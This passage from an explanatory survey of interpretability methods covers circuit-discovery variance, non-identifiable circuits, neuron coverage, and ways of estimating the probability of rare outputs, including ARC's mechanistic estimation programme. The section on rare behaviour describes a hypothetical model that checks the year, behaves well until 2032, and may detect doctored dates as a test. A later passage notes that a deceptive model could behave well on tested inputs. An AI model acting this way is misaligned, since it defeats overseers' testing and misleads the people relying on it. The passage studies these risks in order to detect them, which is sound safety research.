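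Small and inaccurate circuits also account for part of the low overlap. When the method's settings were varied on the instruction-tuned Llama model, circuits had only 3 to 33 connections, so a few borderline choices could change the Jaccard index considerably. Under bootstrap resampling, the two Llama models' circuits for indirect objects gave a different answer from the full model on about two thirds of inputs. GPT-2 Small's circuits were more accurate, with errors of 0.11 for indirect objects and 0.08 for agreement, and more stable, with Jaccard indices of 0.67 and 1.00.

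Changing the settings could matter even more than changing the data. For the task with years, the researchers replaced the average of the scores with their median and also changed how they ablated connections. The two resulting circuits had 28 and 10 connections and shared only three. Their circuit errors were almost identical, at 0.19 and 0.20, which raises the separate problem of different circuits computing the same thing.

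Some of this variation would remain even with better approximations. When the researchers calculated each connection's effect exactly on GPT-2 Small, it typically varied between inputs by about half its average, while the estimates from edge attribution patching varied by more than their average. But with 1,000 independent inputs, the standard error of the exact effects would be only about 1.6 per cent of the average. Much of the instability must therefore come from the cut-off applied afterwards, which separates connections with nearly equal scores.

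The circuits found for the task with years also overlapped somewhat. Only 464 of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 connections appeared in any of the 330 circuits found under varied data and settings. A handful appeared in more than 80 per cent of the circuits, and about half of the 464 appeared in fewer than 10 per cent.

### Three kinds of variance

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates three problems. With resampling variance, the circuit changes when the researcher draws new prompts of the same kind. With rephrasing variance, it changes when the researcher rewords the prompts. With sample-wise variance, the faithfulness of a single circuit differs greatly from prompt to prompt.

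They replace EAP-IG's score with conductance to reduce resampling variance. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient, as if the activation changed equally at every step between the two prompts. Conductance multiplies each step's gradient by the change in that step. The table adapts an example from their proof.

| | Change in activation at each step | Gradient at each step | True effect | EAP-IG score | Conductance |
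|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection A | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 3.33 | 2 |
| Connection B | 3, 3, 3 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 3 | 3 | 3 |

EAP-IG ranks A above B, although B has the larger effect. The new method, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), ranks them correctly. In tests on four models with datasets of 1,000 prompts each, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and often more. CEAP required the same amount of computation, but its circuits were not consistently more faithful.

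Variance from rephrasing prompts is harder to reduce. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, generated from many sentence templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. The circuit found for "The senators like to watch television shows and" favoured the wrong verb form when used on "The teachers the parent", although the full model favoured the right one. This single example was chosen to show that such failures happen, so it doesn't indicate how often they do.

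These results need not conflict with the overlap of 0.80 for paraphrases. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase agreement prompts, and they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets instead of circuits for single prompts. Some of the agreement templates also arguably pose different problems. The verb after "The teachers the parent" must agree with the nearest noun, while the verb in the sentence about senators must agree with the first noun, not with "shows". A model could reasonably handle these differently.

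Wu and colleagues argue that, because a task can take countless forms, a researcher may never find a circuit that covers them all. The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls finding such a circuit impossible, while the full paper calls it infeasible in some places and says it may be challenging in others. The experiments show only that it may be challenging, since countless wordings could still use a small number of circuits. The researchers also tested models trained with most of their weights at zero, which other work had found to have smaller circuits. These models still used different circuits for different templates.

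Sample-wise variance turned out to be mostly a problem with the measure. Unfaithfulness is

U = |1 − Q_circuit / Q_model|,

where Q is how much the output shifts towards the correct answer when the original prompt replaces the corrupted one. If the model's shift is 0.50 and the circuit's is 0.45, U is 0.1. If the shifts are 0.01 and −0.04, the gap is still 0.05, but U is 5. Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the shifts over all prompts before dividing, which gives about 0.2 for these two. The cost is that errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

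### What applies to activation records alone

EAP-IG and CEAP use gradients as well as activations, so some of their problems do not arise in activation sampling. Activation sampling records the exact activation for each input, without approximating gradients. It also does not need corrupted prompts, although the choice of comparison types plays a similar role. For example, adding Marathi to the comparison could make a neuron look less specific to Hindi.

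A researcher who averages activations over a sample and keeps the top 1 per cent of components will also get a different list from a new sample if many components have similar scores near the cut-off. Ratios with small denominators are also unreliable, which is why LAPE needs a filter for neurons that are almost never active.

Different wordings can activate different components, so a record from one template can miss some of them. But the prompt families that ACC++ found in GPT-2 shared many attention heads and differed in the signals those heads received. An activation record could therefore look stable across wordings even though the mechanism had changed, which makes it weaker evidence of a single mechanism than a stable circuit would be.

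### Remedies and their costs

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. Of the remedies here, only this one can reveal that the "song titles" interpretation was specific to the Quora data. Recording on more text takes more compute, but finding datasets that differ in the right ways is harder. Requiring a component to behave the same way in every dataset can also be too strict, since it would discard a component that does something real in only one kind of text.

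Bootstrap resampling takes much less computation with activation records than with most other methods, because the researcher can resample the saved values without running the network again and count how often each neuron appears on the list. Saving one average per text for every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B takes about 1.8 gigabytes for 1,000 texts. Yan and colleagues use the same idea to give each neuron a set of possible concepts instead of a single label. But resampling the Quora questions would probably keep producing questions about songs, so it would not reveal that the pattern was specific to Quora.

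*Certified Circuits* turns resampling into a guarantee. It deletes each example with probability p, finds a circuit from the rest, and repeats this many times. A component is in the final circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and out if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise the method makes no decision about it. With high confidence, the decisions it does make would survive any r additions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

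r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p⌋.

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, r is 4, so guaranteeing stability against four changes requires each run to use only about a tenth of the data. The guarantee does not cover replacing the whole dataset, but the circuits were also up to 56 per cent more accurate than ordinary circuits on unfamiliar kinds of images. The tests included circuits of the neurons with the highest average activations, so the approach also works for activation records.

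Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report stability routinely. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is at least 0.8 over 100 or more bootstrap samples. Only one of the eight combinations of model and task in their published bootstrap results meets this standard. A high index can be misleading, because a method that always returned the same circuit would score 1 on any task, and large circuits overlap more by chance. Two random circuits that each contain 20 per cent of a network's connections would have an index of about 0.11, but at 90 per cent it would be about 0.82. Hanna and colleagues found that high overlap does not guarantee faithfulness, so researchers should report both.

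### Variation as a finding about the model

If different prompts really use different components, the variation between them is a result, and it would be a mistake to average it away. Wu and colleagues take this view of differences in wording, and suggest defining a task as a set of prompts that use the same circuit, rather than a set that people judge to belong together.

This cannot be true of all the variation. When a circuit changes because the researcher changed a setting, the difference comes from the method, since the model and inputs are the same. Any resampling variance that disappears with a better score also comes from the method. To find the source of the remaining variation, a researcher can split the prompts for each wording in half and compare the circuits found on each half. If the halves agree but different wordings disagree, the wording makes a real difference. If the halves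 disagree as much as the wordings do, the sample is too small or the method is too noisy. Wu and colleagues found that circuits within a template were usually very similar, which suggests that the differences between templates are real.

Both views of neuron 221 are partly right. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish directions that track a concept in every dataset from those that track it in only one. The neuron may distinguish questions about songs from other Quora questions, but calling it a song neuron without mentioning Quora would be a mistake.

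Wu and colleagues define a task so that each task has one circuit by definition. This definition is useful only if researchers can predict which circuit a new prompt will use, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to do this yet. One test would be to assign a new wording to a group before tracing its circuit, then check whether that group's circuit reproduces the model's answers to that wording.

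## Whether the data single out one circuit

If we define a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit, we assume that each prompt has one circuit to find, but often several circuits fit the data equally well. An explanation is non-identifiable if a different, incompatible one also passes every test the researcher applies. This problem differs from variance under resampling, because a larger sample won't rule out either of two circuits that really pass.

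### Interchangeable units

Suppose two units, e1 and e2, both compute ReLU(x), the input x is 0 or 1, and the network answers "yes" if e1 + e2 is above 0.5. When x is 1, the sum is 2. Removing either unit lowers the sum to 1, so the answer is still "yes". The circuits {e1} and {e2} are therefore each sufficient, but neither is necessary. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit could return either one.

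A researcher could also require the answer to change when the circuit is removed. That rules out both single units and leaves {e1, e2}. But this rule doesn't always leave one circuit. Suppose the network has a third copy, e3, and the cut-off is 1.5. Any two units give a sum of 2, so each pair is sufficient. One unit gives only 1, so no single unit is sufficient, and removing any pair changes the answer. All three pairs therefore pass every test, and nothing in the data favours one of them.

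### Counting the explanations of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the resampling study's researchers, counts the valid explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

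They first ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of these 85, they then looked for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

A neuron can match more than one logic gate, depending on the cut-off used to interpret its activation. If the activation equals the number of its two inputs that are 1, the neuron computes OR with a cut-off of 0.5 and AND with a cut-off of 1.5.

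They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. One algorithm for XOR is "A or B, but not both", whose intermediate results are "A or B" and "not both". To test a proposed match, they patched in a neuron's value from another input, made the same swap in the algorithm, and checked that the two outputs agreed. They tried only two algorithms, but 159 matches passed for every pair of inputs, and each algorithm had some of them.

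These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. The paper lists every interpretation of one circuit, and four of them differ only in the gate assigned to the output neuron. The two neurons feeding it always have opposite values, so only two of the four possible input combinations occur, and all four gates give the same output for both. Other differences are more substantial, such as one neuron in the same circuit that counts as "not both" in half of the interpretations and as "neither" in the rest.

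As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but more than doubled the total number of interpretations.

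Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It was too large to search exhaustively, so they searched only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output. Each of these forms a valid circuit for the whole network when combined with the unchanged earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many. This result makes it harder to assume that size alone removes the problem, but it doesn't show how common the problem is in language models.

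They discuss accepting several explanations, provided that each is good enough for its purpose, such as predicting or controlling the network's behaviour. They also discuss tightening the criteria. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal justification for anything it leaves out, or to pass several complementary tests. They also consider that no realistic criteria may leave only one explanation.

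The reasonable response depends on how the circuit will be used. Any pair of units is enough to predict the three-unit network's answers, but disabling the behaviour requires knowing about all three, because removing one does not change the answers.

### Wider inputs and interventions

A circuit is observationally faithful over a set of inputs if it gives the same output as the full network on all of them. Adding noisy or unfamiliar inputs to the set can help choose between candidate circuits, but not always. In the network with e1 and e2, an input of 0.3 gives a sum of 0.6, so the network outputs "yes", while either unit alone gives 0.3 and outputs "no". Both circuits fail in exactly the same way, so this input doesn't help choose between them.

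In other cases, no input can distinguish two circuits. In the network with units a to d, which showed how pruning can switch on silent units, a and b both compute ReLU(x), c computes ReLU(b), d computes ReLU(a − 2b), and the output is c + d. The circuits {b, c} and {a, d} both output ReLU(x) for every x, as the full network does, so they are equally faithful on the training data and outside it.

Interventions can distinguish between the candidate circuits. The researcher changes a unit in the full network and checks whether each circuit predicts the effect on the output. If a circuit includes the unit, making the same change there should affect the circuit's output in the same way. If it doesn't, the circuit predicts that the network's output will stay the same. The table shows the results for x = 1, where the output is normally 1.

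| Change | Full network | Predicted by {b, c} | Predicted by {a, d} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a to 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Raise b to 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Set a to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Set b to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Raise a to 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The circuit {b, c} correctly predicts the results of three interventions and {a, d} only one, so the interventions are better evidence for the units that actually produced the output. But {b, c} fails twice, because setting b to 0 and raising a to 3 both switch on d. A researcher who only set b to 0 would have preferred the wrong circuit, {a, d}. The result depends on which interventions the researcher tries, and large ones can switch on units that do nothing on ordinary inputs.

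### A copying task with rare and common words

If several circuits can carry out the same computation, finding different circuits for two input types doesn't show that the network processes those inputs differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this inference by changing the inputs while keeping the task the same.

Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. Every word is a single token. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from one band, based on how often they appear in the models' training text. The researchers matched the bands for word length and used only lowercase words. A fifth condition, the control, mixes the bands in proportion to how common the words are.

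They used five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model and condition, they drew three datasets and found a circuit for each, giving 75 circuits in total. The search algorithm, ACDC, follows the usual workflow of removing connections between attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time. It tests each removal by patching in the connection's value from a corrupted prompt, where random words replace the repeated ones.

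The circuits looked specialised for word frequency. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were consistently a little larger than those for common words. In every model, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than two from different bands, by a small but statistically reliable margin. The average Jaccard index between bands was only 0.37 in Pythia-1.4B, so someone who compared one circuit for rare words with one for common words could easily have concluded that the model uses two mechanisms.

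Repeating the search within each band casts doubt on that conclusion. Two circuits from the same band of Pythia-1.4B had an average index of just 0.39, so most of the difference was not due to word frequency.

### Testing circuits on other bands

The more direct check is to find a circuit on one type of input and run it on another (a cross-condition transfer test). If the two types need different mechanisms, the circuit should do much worse on the second.

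The researchers started from the strict core, the connections present in the circuits for all five conditions. They then added what they call band-specific connections and measured how much accuracy rose on the condition those connections came from and on the other conditions. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own condition | Gain on other conditions |
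|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

The connections helped the other conditions almost as much as their own. In Pythia-1.4B, the gain for the other conditions was 97 per cent as large. The paper calls this mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialization".

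The paper defines band-specific connections as those found in only one condition, and reports elsewhere that they add almost nothing. But in all five models, the gains in this test on a circuit's own condition match the entire difference in accuracy between the strict core and the full circuit. The test therefore probably added every connection outside the core, including many shared by several conditions. If so, the result is still evidence against specialised circuits, but weaker evidence about the connections unique to one band.

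A looser core, made up of connections found in at least three of the five conditions, gives clearer evidence that the circuits share a mechanism. The strict core kept only 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. The looser core closed at least 99 per cent of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Like the intersection of traced paths, the strict core leaves out any step that the model can carry out in more than one way.

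Transfer was better in one direction than the other. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words scored 92 per cent on common words, while circuits for common words scored 72 per cent on rarer ones. The researchers' explanation is that the circuits for rarer words are larger. The results fit this better than the possibility that rare words need something extra, because the circuits for rarer words did at least as well as the others on both kinds of input. They averaged about 83 per cent on their own frequency bands and slightly beat the common-word circuits on common words.

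A small advantage for a circuit's own condition remained, between 1.6 and 2.9 points depending on the model. It was statistically significant in all five models when the researchers ablated connections by patching in values from corrupted prompts, but it disappeared when they used zeros. They attribute the advantage to the patching. With zeros, however, the three largest models gained less than half a point from the added connections on any condition, so any advantage would have been hard to detect. The evidence against a large difference between bands is therefore stronger than the evidence against a small one.

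The researchers also swapped internal states without using the circuits, by copying the residual stream at the last token of one prompt into a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the first prompt at least 94 per cent of the time, and swaps within a band did no better. These swaps worked best in later layers, where the residual stream may already contain the answer, so they provide less evidence about how earlier layers computed it.

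### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

How a researcher runs a circuit affects whether these differences are visible. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections in the circuit and ablates all others. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. If a circuit includes 2 of an attention head's 50 outgoing connections, edge-level evaluation keeps those 2 and source-level evaluation keeps all 50.

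*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that most earlier studies evaluated whole components, which resembles the source-level method. On the strict core, source-level accuracy was 22 points higher than accuracy under the other method in Pythia-70M and 85 points higher in Pythia-1.4B (about 97 per cent versus about 12). Source-level evaluation can therefore give near-perfect accuracy to a circuit that is missing most of what it needs.

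The 85-point figure is for a deliberately incomplete circuit. The full circuits in Pythia-1.4B averaged 88 per cent at the edge level, and the unrestricted model scored 98 per cent, so source-level evaluation has much less room to inflate their accuracy. It could still hide differences between them, because two circuits that use different connections from the same components are identical at the source level.

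### A control with two real mechanisms

The method might have found no different mechanisms here because it could not detect them. To rule this out, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of the prompt determined which rule applied. One rule was to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy the token after it. The other was to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

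Seven of the models learned both rules. The researchers then checked, without using circuits, whether the two rules relied on different parts of the model. In six models, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. The researchers ran the full procedure on those six.

| Comparison | Overlap between circuits | Result of transfer |
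|---|---|---|
| Same rule, different samples | 0.79 | 99.9% of original accuracy |
| Different rules | 0.21 | connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other |

The procedure detected the difference in all six models, which makes the result for word frequency more convincing. But the control used copying through attention and recalling facts through MLP blocks, which are about as different as two mechanisms in a transformer can be. It doesn't show that the procedure would detect two mechanisms that share most of their components, or two that compete within an ordinary language model.

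### How far the result extends

The transfer test could reliably detect only advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. ACDC keeps or removes each connection at all token positions together, so the circuits would not show whether two bands use the same connection at different positions. The circuits' components are whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so they also would not show whether the bands rely on different features inside the same component.

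The same pattern appeared in a second task, subject-verb agreement, although the researchers repeated only some of the tests. Circuits lost less than 2 points on average when applied to another band, and they did statistically significantly better on their own band in only one of the five models. Unlike in the first task, circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger.

In both tasks, the operation is the same for common and rare words, so there was little reason to expect separate mechanisms. The result shows that a difference between circuits isn't enough to establish specialisation. It doesn't show that apparent specialisation is usually false for input types that may need different processing, such as code and poetry.

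### Comparing records of activity

This applies at least as strongly to methods that only record activity. If circuits found by patching can differ even when the mechanism is the same, lists of active components can too.

Activations can differ even when the circuits are interchangeable. In the Pythia models, the final prediction emerged 61 to 72 per cent of the way through the layers for common words and 78 to 90 per cent for rarer ones. An activation record would probably show this difference, and a researcher could mistake it for evidence of two circuits.

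Recording avoids one cause of the problem. A search for a small circuit has to drop some of the interchangeable parts, and slight differences in the data can determine which. A record of the network with e1, e2 and e3 would list all three units every time, but it would not show how the network combines them. Suppose two networks each have two copies, but the first has a cut-off of 0.5, so either copy is enough, and the second has a cut-off of 1.5, so it needs both. Their records are identical, but ablating one unit changes the answer only in the second.

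The opposite mistake is also possible, because a component such as the name-copying head in GPT-2 can be active on both types of input but receive different signals on each.

A researcher can still apply a transfer test to components chosen from activation records. To compare French and Spanish, the researcher selects a set of components for each language, runs the model with only one set intact at a time, and measures performance on both languages. If the French set scores 80 per cent on French and 78 per cent on Spanish, the two sets contain different components but differ little in what they can do. A score of 10 per cent on Spanish would be much stronger evidence of specialisation, as long as the Spanish set does well on Spanish. The sets should also be about the same size, since a larger one may do better on both languages.

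Components chosen by activity may not produce the behaviour on their own, because units such as h3 in the four-unit network matter without being selective. In that case, neither set would score well on either language, and the researcher would learn nothing from the test. The researcher can instead ablate each set and compare the damage on both languages, as the DLN study did. This shows whether the damage is specific to one language, but redundant components can hide part of the damage.

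## Behaviour that the sampled inputs do not show

Ablation, patching and transfer tests all start from inputs on which a behaviour occurs. If the behaviour is rare enough, the sample contains no such input, and the recorded activations may show no sign of the components that produce it.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a behaviour occurs on a share p of inputs. The chance of seeing no cases in n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

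p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

A million clean inputs therefore allow a rate of up to three cases per million. At that rate, a model that answers a billion requests would show the behaviour about 3,000 times. Lowering the limit to one in a billion requires three billion clean inputs.

A sample can also miss components that are rarely active. A neuron that is active on one token in a million has only about a 10 per cent chance of being active on any token in a sample of 100,000, the size the DLN study used for each language. A larger sample would probably include a token that activates it, but LAPE's filter for weak neurons or a frequency threshold might then discard the neuron.

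The 3/n limit assumes independent inputs, and many tokens from the same article count as fewer independent inputs. The limit also holds only for the distribution that the researcher sampled. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that privately checks the year and behaves well until 2032. The model would behave well on any number of documents from before 2032, and the limit would not apply to documents from 2032 onwards. Changing the dates on old articles might not reveal the bad behaviour either, since a capable model could notice the inconsistencies and conclude that it was being tested.

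An activation record of this model might include the component that tracks the year, because the model checks the year on every input. But ablating that component might not change the output on the sampled documents, and whatever components produce the bad behaviour would not activate on any of them.

### Neuron coverage

Software testers have a similar problem. They often measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests run. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed an equivalent for neural networks called neuron coverage:

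coverage = (neurons active above a threshold on at least one test input) / (all neurons).

Low coverage is a useful warning, because if 40 per cent of neurons are inactive on every test input, the tests provide little evidence about what those neurons do when active. High coverage is much weaker evidence that the tests are good. In the network with four hidden units, the inputs P = (1, 0) and Q = (0, 1) activate all four units between them, so two tests give 100 per cent coverage. The input (0, 3) is a stronger version of Q and activates the same units, but its output is 0 − 3 + 2·3 = 3, above the cut-off of 2, so the network classifies it as "P". If the correct answer is "not P", the two tests have missed this mistake despite their full coverage.

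Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) tested whether increasing coverage improves a test set. They generated inputs to activate more neurons, and found that higher coverage came with fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and predictions more biased towards particular classes. This is evidence against using coverage as a target, though it doesn't show that low coverage is good.

Coverage also does not measure which neurons fire together. Hilton suggests a case in which three neurons each respond to one detail of a document, and the model misbehaves only if all three fire together. Ordinary documents could activate each neuron separately, covering all three without triggering the behaviour. A large model has far too many sets of three neurons to test them all.

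### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Instead of waiting for a rare behaviour to appear, a researcher can try to estimate its probability by other means. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this low-probability estimation. Given a distribution of inputs D, a model M, and a test C that equals 1 if the output has a certain property and 0 otherwise, the aim is to estimate

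Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] for x drawn from D,

when this is too small to measure by random sampling. A sample of n inputs nearly always gives an estimate of zero when the probability is far below 1/n, so it can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

The researchers used transformers with one, two and four layers. As a harmless example of rare behaviour, they studied how often a model ranked a particular token as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens for which this had a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model, too few to expect even one case. To estimate the true probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input. A behaviour with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would occur only about four times in that many runs, so the estimates at the low end are uncertain by about half.

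The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution q, where the behaviour is more common, and corrects for the change. If p(x) is an input's original probability, each input that shows the behaviour counts as p(x)/q(x). Suppose a behaviour occurs whenever a certain word is present, and one input in a million contains it. If a researcher adds the word to half of the inputs, each of those inputs has a weight of 0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002. The other half count as zero, so the average is 0.000001, the correct rate, and a few hundred inputs are enough for a good estimate. Finding the word is the difficult part. Wu and Hilton used gradients to look for tokens that raised the target's score, but if such a search finds no triggering input, the estimate is still zero.

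Another of their methods, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), records the final-layer activation for each sampled input and splits it into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 recordings into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and calculates how many of these would produce the target token. QLD can therefore estimate a positive probability for an output that never occurred in the sample. It was less accurate than importance sampling, but both did better than simple sampling.

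QLD treats the two parts as independent, although uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) finds that the resulting errors are mostly overestimates. It also criticises how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. The score was undefined for estimates of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice.

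Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the rare event in stages. If a tenth of activations pass a first level, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on, six stages give an estimate of 0.1⁶, or one in a million, without measuring a tiny probability at any stage. At each stage, the method generates new activations from a distribution fitted to recorded ones. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, the method beat QLD on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. QLD could do better when underestimates counted much more, because it tends to overestimate, which may be the safer error when the rare event is a catastrophe.

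Both methods extrapolate from final-layer activations on ordinary inputs. If the branch in Hilton's 2032 model wrote to a direction in the residual stream that nothing else used, no combination of the recorded activations would contain that direction. Detecting the branch would require looking at the weights that could produce it.

### Inductive and mechanistic estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, now aims to estimate a network's behaviour from its structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* bases its argument on the distinction between inductive and deductive reasoning. Sampling is inductive because the researcher sees that a network's output is high on the sampled inputs and infers that it is high on others too, for some reason that the sample doesn't reveal. A mechanistic estimate instead deduces the average output from the network's structure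 and identifies the reason for it.

The first of two examples shows what structure can add. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Observing the behaviour directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while estimating the probabilities of the three conditions separately would take about three million, a million for each. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because a million samples would contain one case of a condition on average, and often none. With 100 million samples per condition, the error in the product of the three probabilities would be about 17 per cent, and the total of 300 million samples would still be a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸.

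The estimate depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. Three million samples would probably reveal a link that strong but miss a weaker one. For example, if one condition held in 1 per cent of the cases where another did, the two would occur together once in 100 million inputs. That is 10,000 times as often as independence would imply, but the sample would probably still contain no such case. Evidence for independence therefore has to come from the model's structure rather than from co-activation records.

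In the other example, a network takes n bits as input, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests that its average output is 0. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs, and it returns 1 every time. A sampling estimate of the average is 1. The mechanistic estimate is

(100 × 1 + (2ⁿ − 100) × 0) / 2ⁿ = 100 / 2ⁿ.

It uses the 100 known outputs and keeps the original estimate of 0 for all the others, because nothing in the known structure connects them. With n = 20, the result is about 0.0001.

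For most purposes, the sampling estimate is sensible. If the 100 inputs were random, then by the 3/n limit, at most about 3 per cent of inputs give other outputs. If the network always returns 1, the mechanistic estimate is badly wrong until someone explains why it does. ARC accepts this risk because a deceptive model could behave well on the kind of input that people test, and sampling would then generalise from unrepresentative cases.

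The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s standard would also exclude much of the reasoning in activation sampling. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of the center's researchers, gives the example of two neurons in different layers whose activations are correlated on 100 samples. A mechanistic method cannot assume that they are correlated on other inputs and has to derive the correlation from the weights.

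### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. It is called the matching sampling principle, and it concerns a network M with parameters θ. For every architecture, there should be an estimator G, and for every setting of θ, an explanation π no longer than roughly the size of θ, that meet three conditions for every error tolerance ε:

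1. **Time:** G takes at most about as long as running the network 1/ε² times.
2. **Accuracy:** E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
3. **Method:** G is mechanistic.

E and Var are the average and variance over random values of the variable in the subscript. The right-hand side of the second condition is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples. With ε = 0.01, for example, G must be at least as accurate as averaging 10,000 random samples, and take about as long. The explanation can be any string of bits that helps G, even if it makes no sense to a person.

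The network has two inputs, x and a context c, so that there is an average to estimate for each context. If there were only one average, the explanation π could just contain its value. There are many possible contexts, so a short explanation can't list every average and has to contain something more general about the network.

Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough for rare events. If a behaviour has a probability of 10⁻⁶, the typical error from 10,000 samples is 10⁻⁵, ten times the probability. An estimator that always returned 0 would be off by only 10⁻⁶, so it would easily meet the accuracy condition. The condition rules out this estimator only once 1/ε² exceeds a million, by which point sampling would also begin to find cases of the behaviour.

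ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would do much better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure to exploit. Suppose a function has 100 input bits but depends on only ten of them, and its outputs for the 1,024 settings of those ten bits are effectively random zeros and ones. An estimator that uses this structure can check all 1,024 settings and calculate the average exactly, while 1,024 random samples leave a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. With time for only 512 checks, the advantage is small, which is why the general principle is only that the estimator matches sampling.

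The explanation also has to be findable. Under a second version of the principle, which ARC calls "train and explain", an algorithm that tracks the training process could build π in about the time that training takes.

### Results for random networks

The strongest results are for MLPs with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate such a network's average output on normally distributed inputs without running it on any of them.

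A single ReLU neuron shows how this is possible. Suppose its weights are 3 and 4, and its two inputs are drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. The weighted sum is then normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average of ReLU over such a distribution is the standard deviation divided by √(2π), so the neuron's average activation is 5 / 2.507, or about 1.99.

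For a whole network, the method carries a summary of the activations' distribution from one layer to the next. The summary consists of cumulants, which include means, variances, covariances between neurons, and higher-order terms that measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. Tracking more of these terms takes longer but usually gives a better estimate in wide networks.

The researchers prove that their best algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε² to reach a given accuracy, where n is now the number of neurons per layer, compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers small enough errors, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. In tests on ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when they had four. With eight hidden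 layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

To test the algorithm on rare events, the researchers replaced the final ReLU with a function that equals 1 when its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the function's average is the probability that its input is above 3. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Its relative error was below 30 per cent for probabilities of about two in a million, which are so low that 5,695 samples would almost always contain no such events.

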